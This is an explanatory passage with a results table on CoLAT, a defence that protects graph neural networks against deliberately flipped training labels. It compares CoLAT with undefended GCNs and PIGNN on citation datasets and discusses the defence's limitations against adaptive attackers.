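| False labels | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, CoLAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, CoLAT | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 83.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 78.4% |
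| 30% | 35.6% | 67.4% | 41.0% | 59.4% | 49.9% | 71.1% |

CoLAT raises accuracy by 18 to 32 points when 30% of the labels are false and doesn't lower it on clean data, though its gains vary. Under another attack, NTK, it scored 90.6% on a co-authorship network of physicists with 10% false labels but only 52.8% with 20%, compared with 50.0% for an undefended GCN.

Defences designed for random label errors gave much less consistent protection. With 20% of Cora-ML's labels changed, one such method, PIGNN, scored 69.1% under SMulti, compared with 49.3% for an undefended GCN. Under NTK, PIGNN scored 51.6%, slightly worse than the GCN's 53.8%.

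CoLAT was tested only against planned flips of 5 to 50% of the labels, so its performance under random errors is unknown. None of the attacks was designed with knowledge of the defence, which Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An attacker who knew about it might give linked papers the same wrong label, so that neighbours' labels would agree and the detector might miss the errors. In earlier tests of GNN defences, attacks adapted to each defence removed much of its apparent advantage, so CoLAT may also be less robust than its results suggest.
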